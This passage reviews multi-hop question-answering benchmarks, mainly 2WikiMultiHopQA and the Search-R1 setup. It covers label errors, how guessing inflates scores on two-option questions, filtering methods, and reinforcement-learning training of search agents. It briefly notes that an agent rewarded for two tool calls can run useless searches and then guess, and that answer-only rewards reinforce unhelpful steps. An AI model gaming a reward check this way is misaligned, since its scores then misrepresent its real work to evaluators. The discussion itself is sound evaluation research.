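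The researchers used 28 rules of this kind, such as "the father of a father is a paternal grandfather". They started from the output of AMIE, a program that finds logical rules in databases, and checked each rule by hand. A current language model can easily work out what a mother-in-law is, but the wording still gives a search agent less help, because it doesn't show which person to look up first.

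Questions about family relations often have several correct answers. "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?" has a single answer only if this 17th-century king of Gorkha had one grandchild. Ho and colleagues removed questions for which Wikidata listed more than one answer, which is partly why there are so few inference questions. They couldn't remove questions whose other correct answers were missing from Wikidata.

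The average answer is two words long. Yes-or-no answers are the largest group, at 31.2%, and many agent tests remove those questions. Dates make up 17% of answers, films 14% and people 12%.

### How a single-hop model sorted the questions

Ho and colleagues separated easy questions from hard ones using a model based on BERT that could not combine pages. They divided the dataset into five parts, trained the model on four, had it answer the fifth, and repeated this until it had attempted every question. The 154,878 questions it solved went into the training data. The researchers divided the other 37,728 into a harder training set, a development set and a test set, with 12,576 questions in each. As with HotpotQA, the test answers are hidden, so agent tests generally use the development set.

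A model designed to read one page at a time solved 80% of the questions, with an average score of 86.7 F1, even though every question had passed checks that it needed two pages. Guessing on comparison questions accounts for some of this. Another likely cause is that the same people, films and countries recur across the generated questions, so the four-fifths used for training cover many of the facts behind the rest. The MuSiQue team later split its data to prevent this overlap.

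Ho and colleagues found that a single-hop BERT model scored 55.9 F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 64.6 on HotpotQA, and they took the gap as evidence that their questions require multi-hop reasoning. This evidence is weak, because a model that can't connect two pages still got more than half of the available points. It also beat the older multi-hop model from the HotpotQA paper, which scored 41.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Trivedi and colleagues later trained a model on the supplied paragraphs without showing it the question, and it scored 50 F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 18 on HotpotQA. Presumably it learned to spot the two paragraphs that belonged together and to pick out the kind of fact that usually answers the template questions. A search agent can't use that shortcut because it has to find its own pages.

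### How well people did

Graduate students answered 100 questions from the test set with the ten paragraphs in front of them, three students to each question. Their average exact match score was 80.7. The paper also gives an upper bound of 91.0, the score when a question counts as correct if at least one of its three students matched the reference answer. On the other nine questions, none of the three matched.

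The corresponding upper bound was 91.8 F1, compared with 98.8 for HotpotQA. Ho and colleagues suggest that some questions have no answer on the supplied pages because Wikipedia and Wikidata don't match. By August 2023 a system called Beam Retrieval had reached 88.5 EM on the test set, well above the average student's score. Near that level, a gain of a few points may only mean that a system has learned the dataset's naming conventions.

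### Wrong answers in the answer key

The program accepted a Wikidata triple if the object's name appeared on the subject's Wikipedia page. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the spouse of Rakel Dink, a Turkish Armenian activist. His name appears in the first sentence of her page, but only because she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation, so a reader can't tell from that sentence that they were married. Ho and colleagues filtered out many such cases, then checked 100 training questions by hand and found eight more. WikiHop, an earlier dataset based on Wikidata, had the same rate of discrepancies in a sample of 100, according to *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017).

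With a sample of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. It is probably higher in the development set than in the training set, because the development set contains only questions that the single-hop model got wrong, and a faulty reference answer can cause that. Some of these faults matter less to a search agent than to a reader with ten fixed paragraphs. An agent can find out elsewhere that Rakel Dink was married to Hrant Dink. But if Wikidata is wrong, an agent that reads Wikipedia correctly is marked wrong.

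A larger automatic check found fewer problems. *ConRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the bridge entity appeared on both relevant pages for the 6,785 compositional and inference questions in the development set. It was missing from at least one page in 95 cases, or 1.4%. In MuSiQue, the same problem affected 6% of the bridge entities checked. But the test only required every word of the name to occur somewhere on the page, so it would have passed the page on Rakel Dink.

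Other labels are correct but inconsistent. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) points out that the reference answer to one question about a person's nationality is "English", while the answer to another is "France". An agent that answers "French" to the second gets no credit under EM or F1. Place names cause similar problems. *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that gave the birthplace of Kévin Ledanois's father as "Montreuil-sous-Bois". The reference answer is "Montreuil", a shorter name for the same town. Even F1 gives this answer no credit, because the usual scoring program deletes hyphens without leaving a space, and "montreuilsousbois" has no word in common with "montreuil".

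A later update to the dataset added a list of alternative names for answers and a scoring program that accepts them. The list covers all compositional and inference questions, but only the comparison questions that involve countries. Tests that score by exact match against the original answers still mark these alternative names wrong.

Ambiguous names seem to be less of a problem in 2WikiMultiHopQA than in datasets that join existing questions, such as MuSiQue. *GRASP* (2026) examined 50 failures of a multi-hop agent and traced six to questions that meant one entity when the reference answer required another with the same name. Those failures included three- and four-hop questions, so they probably came from MuSiQue. The program that generated 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions followed links between specific Wikidata entries. Where a title is ambiguous, the question may include Wikipedia's label,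 as in "film Whispers (1990 Film)".

Nobody seems to have audited the development set closely by hand. *Delegate or Pay* (2026) cites an audit of two similar datasets, WebQSP and CWQ, which are also built on a database of facts. It found that about half of the sampled reference answers were incorrect. The checks on 2WikiMultiHopQA suggest a much lower error rate, but one still high enough to make a difference of two or three points between good systems hard to interpret.

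### Evidence triples and the joint score

Each question comes with the triples that produced it, which Ho and colleagues call its evidence. In the full test, a system has to give the answer, identify the sentences that support it and write out the triples. The joint score combines the three tasks:

joint precision = answer precision × sentence precision × triple precision

joint recall = answer recall × sentence recall × triple recall

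joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Joint EM gives a point only if all three parts match the reference exactly. Suppose a system answers the *Rough Going* question correctly and picks the right sentences, but its first triple names the film's star, Franklyn Farnum, as the director. One of its two triples is right, so triple precision and recall are both 0.5. Joint F1 is also 0.5, and joint EM is 0. If only the answer were scored, the system would get full marks.

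The first model tested matched 36.5% of the answers in the test set but got all three parts right (joint EM) on only 0.35% of questions. The students averaged 80.7% on answers and 53.0% on joint EM. Ho and colleagues attribute much of the students' difficulty with the triples to names, since one person can have several in Wikidata and the reference uses only one.

The relation has to match too. Fu and colleagues showed how much this matters with two versions of a system that split each question into look-ups, answered them in turn and compared the results where necessary. One version chose relations from the 35 labels in the dataset, while the other copied words from the question.

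| Development set | Answer EM | Triple EM | Joint EM | Students' rating of the reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations from the dataset's labels | 71.6 | 55.9 | 50.6 | 4.03 |
| Relations copied from the question | 69.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 4.22 |

For the question of whether Osita Chidoka or David Faurschou is younger, the second version produced the triple (Osita Chidoka, younger, 18 July 1971). The fact and the answer were right, but Wikidata labels the relation "date of birth". Seven graduate students rated the second version's reasoning at least as highly as the first version's, so the triple score partly measures whether a system has learned Wikidata's vocabulary.

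Requiring one particular chain can also be unfair. Bänziger and colleagues gave their system the starting entity and the answer and asked how the two were related. In a sample of 1,000 questions, it produced 61 chains that went through a different entity from the reference chain, and a blind check against the retrieved pages found 58 of them valid. The original 2WikiMultiHopQA questions leave less room for alternative chains because they specify which relations to follow.

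### What answer-only tests leave out

Tests of search agents usually keep only the question and the answer and discard the triples, which would be awkward to use anyway for the reasons above. Without the triples, a lucky guess scores the same as a correctly reasoned answer. This affects bridge-comparison questions most, because an agent can misidentify both films' directors and still pick the right film about half the time.

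The list of relevant pages partly makes up for this loss. *PRISM* (2025) used the list to sort a system's wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and found that the system had retrieved every relevant page for about a third of them. Compositional and inference questions accounted for 84% of the wrong answers but only 54% of the development set.

*DetouR* reports a larger share: before the paper's main improvement, 55% of its agents' wrong answers came when the agent already had all the relevant pages. Given only the relevant pages, the model that wrote the answers scored just 48.8 EM, far below the students' average. With that model, even an agent that searched perfectly would have failed more than half of the questions. These failures could come from poor reading, a differently worded answer or a bad label, so scoring only the answers is an imprecise way to compare search methods.

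### Following relations that the question names

A high score on 2WikiMultiHopQA shows that a system can find a stated fact about a named entity and use it to find another, but not that it can decide what to look for. The question contains the starting point and, except in inference questions, the relations in plain words. In 2021 a classifier built by Fu and colleagues identified the relations with 99.9% accuracy and the question type with 100%. The system's remaining task was to look up the facts and, for some questions, compare them.

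A system also has little need to weigh sources. Each fact has one designated page and one accepted value, both taken from well-organized reference works. If two pages disagree about where Wally Van was born, an agent gets no credit for noticing the conflict or working out which page is more reliable.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *HopWeaver*, argue that question sets built from structured data inherit its gaps and its fixed list of relations. Their alternative starts with a randomly chosen document. A language model picks an entity in it, a search finds a second document with different information about that entity, and the model writes one question about each document and merges the two. These questions can cover anything the documents describe, including events and causes that don't fit a database. However, the method relies on a language model to reject questions that are ambiguous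 or need only one document, whereas a program can apply the four string checks in 2WikiMultiHopQA identically to every chain.

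## Removing yes-no and either-or questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA

About half of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA have only two possible answers. An agent that has found nothing can guess the answer to "Are both directors from the same country?" or "Which film came out first, A or B?" and be right about half the time. Removing these questions before a search test makes the score depend more on what the agent found, but it also removes many useful questions, including every one that requires four pages.

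### What guessing adds to a score

Ho and colleagues report that 31.2% of all answers are yes or no, or about 60,100 questions. The dataset has 98,149 comparison and bridge-comparison questions, 51% of the total. About 38,000 of these have an answer other than yes or no, and nearly all of those are either-or questions. Film titles make up 13.5% of all answers, and these must come from questions that name two films, because no template for chain questions asks for a film.

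The program paired entities at random, so most pairs had little in common and the answer to most of its yes-no questions was "no". Ho and colleagues later balanced the two answers, which prevented a system from scoring well by always answering "no". A system should still get about half of these questions right by guessing.

Suppose an agent can solve a share p of the questions, the same for every type, and guesses whenever it can't solve a two-option question. Its expected score is:

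score = p + 0.51 × (1 − p) / 2

An agent that solves 40% of the questions therefore scores about 55%. The table compares that score with the scores after removing only the yes-no questions and after removing both the yes-no and either-or questions.

| Share the agent can solve | Score on all questions | Without yes-no questions | Without yes-no and either-or questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 14% | 0% |
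| 40% | 55% | 49% | 40% |
| 60% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| 80% | 85% | 83% | 80% |

Guessing helps weak agents most, so it also brings agents' scores closer together. The 20-point gap between an agent that solves 40% of the questions and one that solves 60% shrinks to 15 points.

An agent that has done part of the work can often beat even odds. Suppose it has to say which of two directors was born first and has found only one birth date. If that date is 1880, that director is probably the older one. If the date falls in the middle of the usual range, it tells the agent almost nothing about who was born first. When the two dates are unrelated, as they roughly are for randomly paired films, an agent with a good sense of the usual range can be right three times out of four on average. On a chain question, an agent that stops halfway normally gets no credit.

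Agent tests generally use the development set, where the shares of question types are slightly different. Bänziger and colleagues counted 6,785 compositional and inference questions among its 12,576, so the other 5,791, or 46%, are comparison or bridge-comparison questions. If an agent solves 40% of each type and guesses right on half of the remaining comparison and bridge-comparison questions, it scores about 54%.

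The development set may also have a different balance of yes and no answers, since it contains only questions that a single-hop model got wrong. If that model tended to answer "no", the questions it got wrong will tend to have the answer "yes". It is safer to count the answers than to assume they are evenly split.

### Three ways to filter

A researcher can filter by the reference answer, by the question's type label or by its wording.

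| Delete a question if... | Left in the whole dataset | Left in the development set | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| its reference answer is yes or no | about 132,500 | about 9,000, if yes-no questions are as common among its comparisons as in the whole dataset | Keeps either-or questions |
| its label is comparison or bridge-comparison | 94,457 | 6,785 | Depends on labels that other datasets lack |
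| a pattern or a language model detects a yes-no question or two named options | close to 94,457 | close to 6,785 | Misreads some questions |

Filtering by answer takes one line of code and rarely removes a question that should stay. But either-or questions make up 29% of the remaining questions, so the agent in the example above still gains nine points from guessing.

Type labels are the most reliable way to filter 2WikiMultiHopQA because the program that generated each question also recorded its type. They are less useful for a test that mixes datasets. Shen and colleagues wanted comparable questions from three datasets and could select them by label in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. MuSiQue records only the number of hops, so they used its two-hop questions as a substitute for bridge questions. In other datasets, a chain question can also have a yes-no answer, and a filter that removes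 only comparisons would miss it. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026) gives the example "Is the capital of the birthplace of Person C Town A?"

Questions can be filtered by their wording in any dataset. *BoolQ* (2019) found yes-no questions among Google searches by checking whether the first word was on a list of indicator words. Yang and colleagues needed a more complicated rule for HotpotQA, where the word that shows the question type often appears partway through a long sentence. They looked for words such as "who", "is" and "did", took the first one if it was among the first three words of the question, and otherwise took the last one.

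Either-or questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA are easy to spot because their templates usually end with two names joined by "or". A pattern that matches only "or" would also delete a question about the director of the film *Dead or Alive* and miss "Of these two directors, who is older?" A language model should make fewer such mistakes. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) includes a suitable prompt, which sorts questions into yes-no, two-option and other, and counts a question as two-option only if both options appear in it.

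None of these filters removes questions that have only a few likely answers. Many chain questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA ask for a person's country, religion, occupation or cause of death. An agent that knows a film is Italian can guess the director's nationality without identifying the director. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) count small answer spaces and wording that narrows the plausible answers as guessing vulnerabilities. By that standard, a filter for yes-no and either-or questions removes only the most obvious guessable questions.

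### How search tests treat these questions

Many tests keep the comparison questions. The *DetouR* test used 1,500 questions chosen at random from the development set. *Model What Matters* (2026) lists all 12,576 development questions as a test set and says they require comparing two entities, though fewer than half do.

*HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test for agents that browse the live web, applies a broader filter to its own questions. Seven models tried 500 submitted questions without internet access, and the researchers removed the 54 that at least two models answered correctly. For the 67 that only one model answered correctly, they also asked a language model whether the answer was specific enough that someone with ordinary background knowledge would be unlikely to guess it. This check led them to remove 23 more, leaving 423.

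A filter like this removes most two-option questions, even though it doesn't check the question type. If seven models each guess independently at even odds, the chance that at least two are right is 94%. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a stricter rule for training data, which drops a question if a model without tools answers it correctly even once in eight attempts. If the model guessed at random, a two-option question would pass this rule only once in 256 times. But neither rule distinguishes a lucky guess from a remembered fact, so both also remove questions that are hard to guess if the models remember the answers.

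*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a different safeguard, also used in training. The agent gets a reward for a correct answer only if it has made at least two successful tool calls. This stops it from answering immediately, but it can still run two useless searches and then guess.

No study seems to have run the same web agent on 2WikiMultiHopQA with and without the comparison questions. The best available evidence of the filter's effect comes from a test that used a small fixed corpus and reported scores for each question type.

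### Scores by question type

In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-Wiki, a system that rewrites source passages as linked pages that an agent can search and read. They compared it with simpler ways of using the same language model, GLM-5.1. In one, the model answered closed-book, without any passages. In two others, it received five passages from a single search, which matched keywords in one case and meaning in the other (dense retrieval). They used the first 500 questions in the dataset and searched only the 3,440 passages that came with them.

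The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is an estimate for compositional and inference questions only. The published scores fit a sample of about 45% comparison questions of both kinds, 43% compositional questions and 12% inference questions.

| Method | Comparison | Bridge-comparison | Compositional | Inference | All | Without comparisons (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
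| Closed-book | 81.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 64.3 | 63.8 | 55 |
| Keyword search | 95.2 | 91.9 | 63.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 67 |
| Dense retrieval | 98.1 | 92.4 | 67.7 | 80.4 | 81.5 | 70 |
| LLM-Wiki | 98.9 | 98.3 | 83.3 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 85 |

Without any documents, the model scored 81.5 on comparison questions and 52.3 on compositional ones. Guessing explains only part of that gap. If the model knew the answer to a share k of the comparisons and guessed the rest at even odds, it would be right on k + (1 − k)/2 of them. A score of 81.5 then puts k at about 63%, which is still higher than its score on compositional questions. That is plausible, since a comparison often depends on two well-documented facts about named people, while a compositional question also requires the model to remember the person who links them.

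The same calculation gives 38% for bridge-comparison questions. After correcting for guessing, these were the hardest type to answer from memory, even though their raw score makes them look easier than both kinds of chain question.

The filter would matter most when comparing the better systems. Dense retrieval and LLM-Wiki both score close to the maximum on comparison questions and are almost level there, but they are nearly 16 points apart on compositional questions. Removing both kinds of comparison question would increase LLM-Wiki's overall lead from about 10 points to about 15.

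Removing yes-no and either-or questions would not do much to distinguish systems that search from those that don't. Dense retrieval's lead over the closed-book model would shrink slightly, from 18 points to about 16. A single search helped with comparisons at least as much as with compositional questions, probably because a comparison question names the entities to look up. These results may not hold for a search of all Wikipedia, where even a named entity's page can be harder to find than among 3,440 passages.

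### Telling lucky guesses from remembered answers

The calculation above assumes that a model without the facts guesses at even odds. A more direct approach is to check which questions it answers correctly without documents. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* does this for MADQA, a set of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents. Six models answered the roughly 500 test questions without seeing the documents. The researchers told them to answer every question and to pick at random if it was a yes-no question. Another model then sorted the correct answers into those for yes-no questions, those for other two-option questions, and the rest, which the researchers treated as memory.

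On average, the models got 11.2% of the questions right. GPT-5 did best with 75 correct answers, or 15.2%. Nineteen of these were to yes-no questions and 15 were to questions that offered two options. The other 41 included facts that would be hard to guess, such as the year a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened (1934). The researchers estimate that luck accounts for about 3 of the 11 percentage points and memory for the other 8.

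The published estimate for luck is probably too low. It equals half of each model's correct answers to two-option questions, but luck depends on how many of these questions the model didn't know the answer to, including those it got wrong. If a model knew none of the answers, every correct one would be a lucky guess, and luck would account for about 6 points. The published estimate would be right if the models knew about a third of the answers. The total number of two-option questions would help settle this, but the researchers classified only the questions that models got right.

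Their method is still useful for 2WikiMultiHopQA, even though type labels already identify nearly all the two-option questions. A tester could run the agent's underlying model closed-book, count right and wrong answers separately for each type, and compare each count with the 50-50 split expected from guessing. Guessing is also a much bigger problem on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where random guessing alone could add 25 points to a score. On MADQA, two-option questions added about 6 points to the average score without documents.

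### What the filter throws away

Removing both comparison types leaves only questions that need two pages. The four-page questions are the only ones in the dataset that test whether an agent can follow two chains at once and combine their results. But they don't require longer chains. An agent comparing the directors of two films can look up both films and then both directors, so it never needs more than two searches in sequence.

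Ming and colleagues describe one such question, whether *The Gamecock* or *Monster A Go-Go* has the older director. Dense retrieval found the pages on the two films and three irrelevant pages, but neither director's biography, and the model wrongly chose *The Gamecock*. The LLM-Wiki agent followed links from the films to their directors and found that Herschell Gordon Lewis (*Monster A Go-Go*) was born in 1926 and Pasquale Festa Campanile (*The Gamecock*) in 1927, so it answered correctly.

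That example shows what these questions can test, but dense retrieval still scored 92.4 on bridge-comparison questions overall. If retrieval often missed the biographies, the model must have remembered many of the dates or guessed. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), a study of the steps that reasoning models write out, also suggests that bridge-comparison questions are easy for current models. For every model tested, 94% to 100% of responses to these questions had fully correct hops, compared with only 50% to 68% for plain comparison questions, where irrelevant steps accounted for 25% to 45% of the errors.

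Judging by the results from 2020, however, the questions that the filter would remove seem to be the hardest. The baseline model that Ho and colleagues built for the dataset matched 50.4% of the answers to compositional questions and 41.1% of those to inference questions, but only 26.5% for comparison questions and 18.5% for bridge-comparison questions.

But the last two scores are well below random guessing. This is most likely because the test set, like the development set, contains only questions that the single-hop model got wrong. On a two-option question, another model with similar habits will tend to pick the same wrong option, and so score below the 50% expected from guessing. The low scores may therefore reflect how alike the two models were more than how hard comparisons are for a current agent.

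Brehme and Jatowt found that systems scored lower on yes-no questions than on other questions of the same type. They used language models to write new questions from the text of HotpotQA and MuSiQue, then tested seven combinations of search method and model. On a correctness scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.29 for yes-no comparisons and 0.39 for other comparisons. The corresponding scores were 0.32 and 0.48 for chain questions, and 0.38 and 0.58 for intersection questions.

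The systems retrieved the relevant passages about equally often for both kinds of question, so poor searching doesn't explain the gap. The gap also doesn't show that yes-no questions are hard to guess, because systems that guessed every time would have averaged about 0.5 if each answer were scored as simply right or wrong. The systems may have declined to answer when the evidence was missing, as the same models did at least 93% of the time in a separate test with irrelevant passages. The scoring method, which relies on a language model, may also have marked down correct answers that weren't worded as a bare "yes" or "no". Either way, the result depends on how the systems were set up and scored, and an agent that always answers can still gain from guessing.

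Comparison questions are also easier to grade. A program can check "yes" or "no" without having to handle alternative names, and in an either-or question the agent can copy the name as the question spells it. The filter leaves only answers that the agent has to phrase for itself, including place names and nationalities, which can fail exact match even when the answer is correct. Filtering therefore reduces guessing, but a larger share of the answers marked wrong will be correct answers in a different form. It makes sense to combine the filter with the dataset's list of alternative names or a good LLM judge.

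Answering comparison questions may also be partly a separate skill. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, trained small models to search in invented worlds, with or without comparison questions in the training set. Adding comparison questions improved the models mainly on real comparison questions, while training on plain chain questions helped more with other question types. A test without comparison questions would not have shown the first effect, and a single overall score could have hidden both.

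### Alternatives to deleting questions

The simplest alternative is to keep every question and report a score for each type. Readers can then ignore the comparison questions without anyone having to rerun the agent. Separate scores also don't depend on how many comparison questions are in the sample, as an overall score does.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) aims for 70% bridge questions and 30% comparisons in its HotpotQA sample, which it describes as close to the development set's mix. But only 20% of the development set is comparisons (1,487, against 5,918 bridge questions). If an agent can solve 40% of questions, the larger share of comparisons adds 3 points to its score from guessing.

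Another option is to correct the score for chance. If an agent answers a share s of two-option questions correctly, then the estimated share that it really solved is:

corrected score = 2s − 1

A score of 80% becomes 60%, and 50% becomes zero. Subtracting a point for every wrong answer has the same effect, and also removes any reason to guess if an agent is allowed to decline.

The correction doubles the statistical error. A random sample of 500 development questions would contain about 230 comparisons, and a score of 80% on those would have a margin of error of about 5 points before correction and 10 points after. The formula also assumes that guesses are random. It converts the 2020 model's score on comparisons to minus 47%, which is impossible for a share of questions solved. It also overstates the performance of an agent that finds one date and makes an informed guess about the other.

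Testers can also read the agent's transcripts to see whether it found the facts before answering. Mohl and colleagues built language-model scanners that look for guessing and other flaws in transcripts from agent tests. These scanners worked much better on some tests and models than on others, so they are more useful for finding suspicious answers than for correcting a score.

The most thorough solution is to reword the questions so that they ask for the underlying facts. 2WikiMultiHopQA suits this because every question comes with the facts behind its answer. One question asks whether Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins lived longer. The dataset records that Haecker lived from 1879 to 1945 and Watkins from 1875 to 1945. The reworded question could ask for both men's dates of birth and death, and a program could check all four and work out who lived longer. An agent would be very unlikely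 to guess all four dates, and it would still need both pages.

The same change would preserve the four-page questions, since an agent asked when the directors of *The Gamecock* and *Monster A Go-Go* were born must complete both chains. It would also have exposed a fault in the original question. *Monster A Go-Go* has a second director, Bill Rebane, who was younger than Campanile, so the answer depends on which director the agent chooses. Ho and colleagues had intended to use only films with a single director.

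Rewording should work best for dates, which are the easiest facts to check and, according to Ho and colleagues, are quite consistent between Wikipedia and Wikidata. It helps less with questions about nationality. One yes-no question is whether the directors of *FAQ: Frequently Asked Questions* and *The Big Money* came from the same country. Asking for the countries would be better than accepting "no", but an agent might guess Spain and the United Kingdom from the names Carlos Atanes and John Paddy Carstairs, and the grader would have to treat "British" and "UK" as the same answer.

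## Search-R1: iterative search over a fixed copy of Wikipedia

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to search a fixed copy of Wikipedia by rewarding them for correct final answers. Many later papers use the same corpus, the same kind of search tool and the same seven question sets, four of which are multi-hop. Their scores still may not be comparable, because small differences in set-up can change a score by more than a new training method does.

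### The corpus and the retriever

The corpus is English Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, split into about 21 million passages of 100 words. The passages come from whole articles, so an agent can take the shortcut through a director's list of films. It can also find the right article but retrieve the wrong passage from it.

A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. A dense retriever tries to match meaning. It uses a small language model, in this case E5, to turn each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts on similar subjects should get similar vectors. The software computes the passage vectors once and stores them. When a query arrives, E5 turns it into a vector q, and the software compares it with each passage vector p:

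similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The search tool returns the three passages with the highest values.

This lets a query about someone's birthplace match a passage that only says where the person "was born". Rare names are harder to match. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used the same retriever family and a 2018 Wikipedia, includes a run in which the agent searches for Martín Ramírez Pech, a Mexican politician. All the results are about a different Martín Ramírez, who died in 1963. The agent detects the mistake and adds "political party" to its next query.

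Returning more passages per search doesn't always help. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using one, three or five passages per search. Its average exact match score over the seven datasets was 37.5 with one passage, 43.1 with three and 40.0 with five. They suggest that one passage too often lacks the needed fact, while five bring in irrelevant text that trains the model to rely less on its search results.

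### One training step

Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. One of the paper's examples asks, "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The answer is McComb, Mississippi. If this question came up in training, the step would go as follows:

1. The software draws 512 questions from the training sets of HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. It puts each one into a prompt that explains how to mark reasoning, queries and answers.
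2. The model writes some reasoning and a query, "Curious fragrance information". When it closes the query marker, the software pauses it, runs the search and pastes in the results. One passage names Britney Spears.
3. The model continues from the longer text and searches for "Britney Spears birthplace". It can go on until it writes an answer or uses up its limit of four actions. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the software tells it to rethink, which costs an action.
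4. The software compares the final answer with the reference. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The searches themselves earn nothing.
5. A second model, the critic, has estimated the reward at each point in the text. The actual reward minus this estimate is called the advantage, A. If the critic expected 0.3, a correct answer gives an advantage of 0.7 and a wrong one gives −0.3.
6. The software adjusts the model to make text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely.

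The last two steps follow an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each token, or word piece, it tries to increase

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where the ratio is the token's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip removes any benefit from raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one step, or from lowering a bad token's by more than 20%. A small extra penalty keeps the model close to its original version. Jin and colleagues ran 500 steps.

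Much of the text in each run is copied from Wikipedia, so training skips those tokens and adjusts the model only on the text it wrote. When the researchers removed this rule, the 7B model's average score fell from 43.1 to 34.3.

Chen and colleagues used a related algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model attempts each question five times, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the average of the five. The reward is the answer's F1 score, or 0.1 if F1 is zero but the format is correct. Partial credit lets the model learn from near misses, but it also rewards answers like "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter", which names the father instead of the grandfather.

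Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts at a question if they all earn the same reward. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, found identical rewards in 41% to 48% of the groups they sampled while training three models.

Rewarding only the answer also reinforces the other steps in a successful run, whether or not they helped. In the *Curious* run, the agent's third search was for the location of McComb, although it had already read that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi. Jin and colleagues describe this as self-verification. It may equally be an unnecessary search that training rewarded because the answer was right.

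### What Bamboogle adds

The multi-hop part of the suite consists of the development sets of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, plus Bamboogle. The researchers discard the paragraphs that came with the first three sets and keep only the questions and answers.

Bamboogle has 125 two-hop questions. Its creators wrote questions by hand and kept only those that a popular internet search engine failed to answer. That should exclude questions like the one about Kasper Schmeichel's father, where searching for the question itself leads straight to the answer page. They also didn't use a template or a large group of crowd workers, so an agent gains less from having learned the patterns in the other datasets. Neither Search-R1 nor ReSearch trained on Bamboogle.

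For a 14B model, Bamboogle is mostly a test of memory and reasoning, because the model can remember the two facts and combine them even when a search engine fails to answer the question. Jin and colleagues also trained a 14B model by reinforcement learning without a search tool. It scored 48.8 on Bamboogle, while the version with search scored 52.8, a difference of five questions. Search helped much more on MuSiQue, where it raised the score from 11.7 to 24.1.

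### Results against simpler methods

The table gives EM scores for 7B models. All rows except the last come from Jin and colleagues. Chen and colleagues ran their own closed-book and single-search baselines and got scores within 2.5 points of those in the table.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 |
| Closed-book, after reinforcement learning | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
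| Single search with the question as the query | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| ReSearch | 43.5 | 47.6 | 22.3 | 42.4 |

Repeated searching helps most on MuSiQue, where Search-R1 scored more than three times as high as a method that searches only once. This fits the dataset's design, since its questions rarely contain the words needed for the last query.

The comparison with a single search is somewhat unfair, because the single-search model had no extra training. Reinforcement learning raised the average score without documents on these four sets from about 15 to 22, presumably by teaching the model to reason more carefully, guess when unsure and give short answers in the expected form. Search-R1 averaged 36, so its 14-point lead over the trained model without documents is a better estimate of what searching added.

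Failing to follow the answer format can greatly lower an untrained model's score. When Liu and colleagues gave untrained models a search tool, an 8B model scored 15.7 EM on HotpotQA, while a 4B model from the same family scored 30.4. They attribute this mainly to the larger model's failure to follow the format. But format doesn't explain ReSearch's lead over a single search on HotpotQA, which grew from 12 points to 14 when an LLM judged the answers.

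The 2WikiMultiHopQA scores need a different correction, because these tests keep all the yes-no and either-or questions. Guessing on only the comparison questions would earn about 23 points on the development set. The closed-book scores are barely higher, at 24.4, 25.0 and 25.3 for models of 3B, 7B and 14B. On TriviaQA, where answers are hard to guess, the same models scored 28.8, 40.8 and 53.1. The larger models clearly store more facts, but their 2WikiMultiHopQA scores are hardly any higher.

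After the same correction for guessing as before, Search-R1's score of 38.2 corresponds to solving about 20% of the questions, and ReSearch's 47.6 to about 32%. These figures are rough, but ReSearch's lead looks larger with the correction than without it.

### Comparable results from 2026

The closest comparison from 2026 is *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* by Li, Chen and colleagues, which uses the same corpus, retriever family and training questions as Search-R1. They found that GRPO training often collapses because updates make useful tokens from successful runs much less likely, after which the algorithm can hardly learn from those tokens again. Their method, SAPO, adds a penalty whenever an update lowers the probability of a token from a run with an above-average reward.

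| Agent | Parameters | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, trained with GRPO | 3B | 33.1 | 31.0 | 12.4 | 23.2 |
| Search-R1, trained with PPO | 7B | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| Search-R1, trained with PPO | 14B | 46.8 | 47.0 | 24.1 | 52.8 |
| ReSearch | 32B | 46.7 | 44.9 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| SAPO | 3B | 45.6 | 44.8 | 20.3 | 43.2 |

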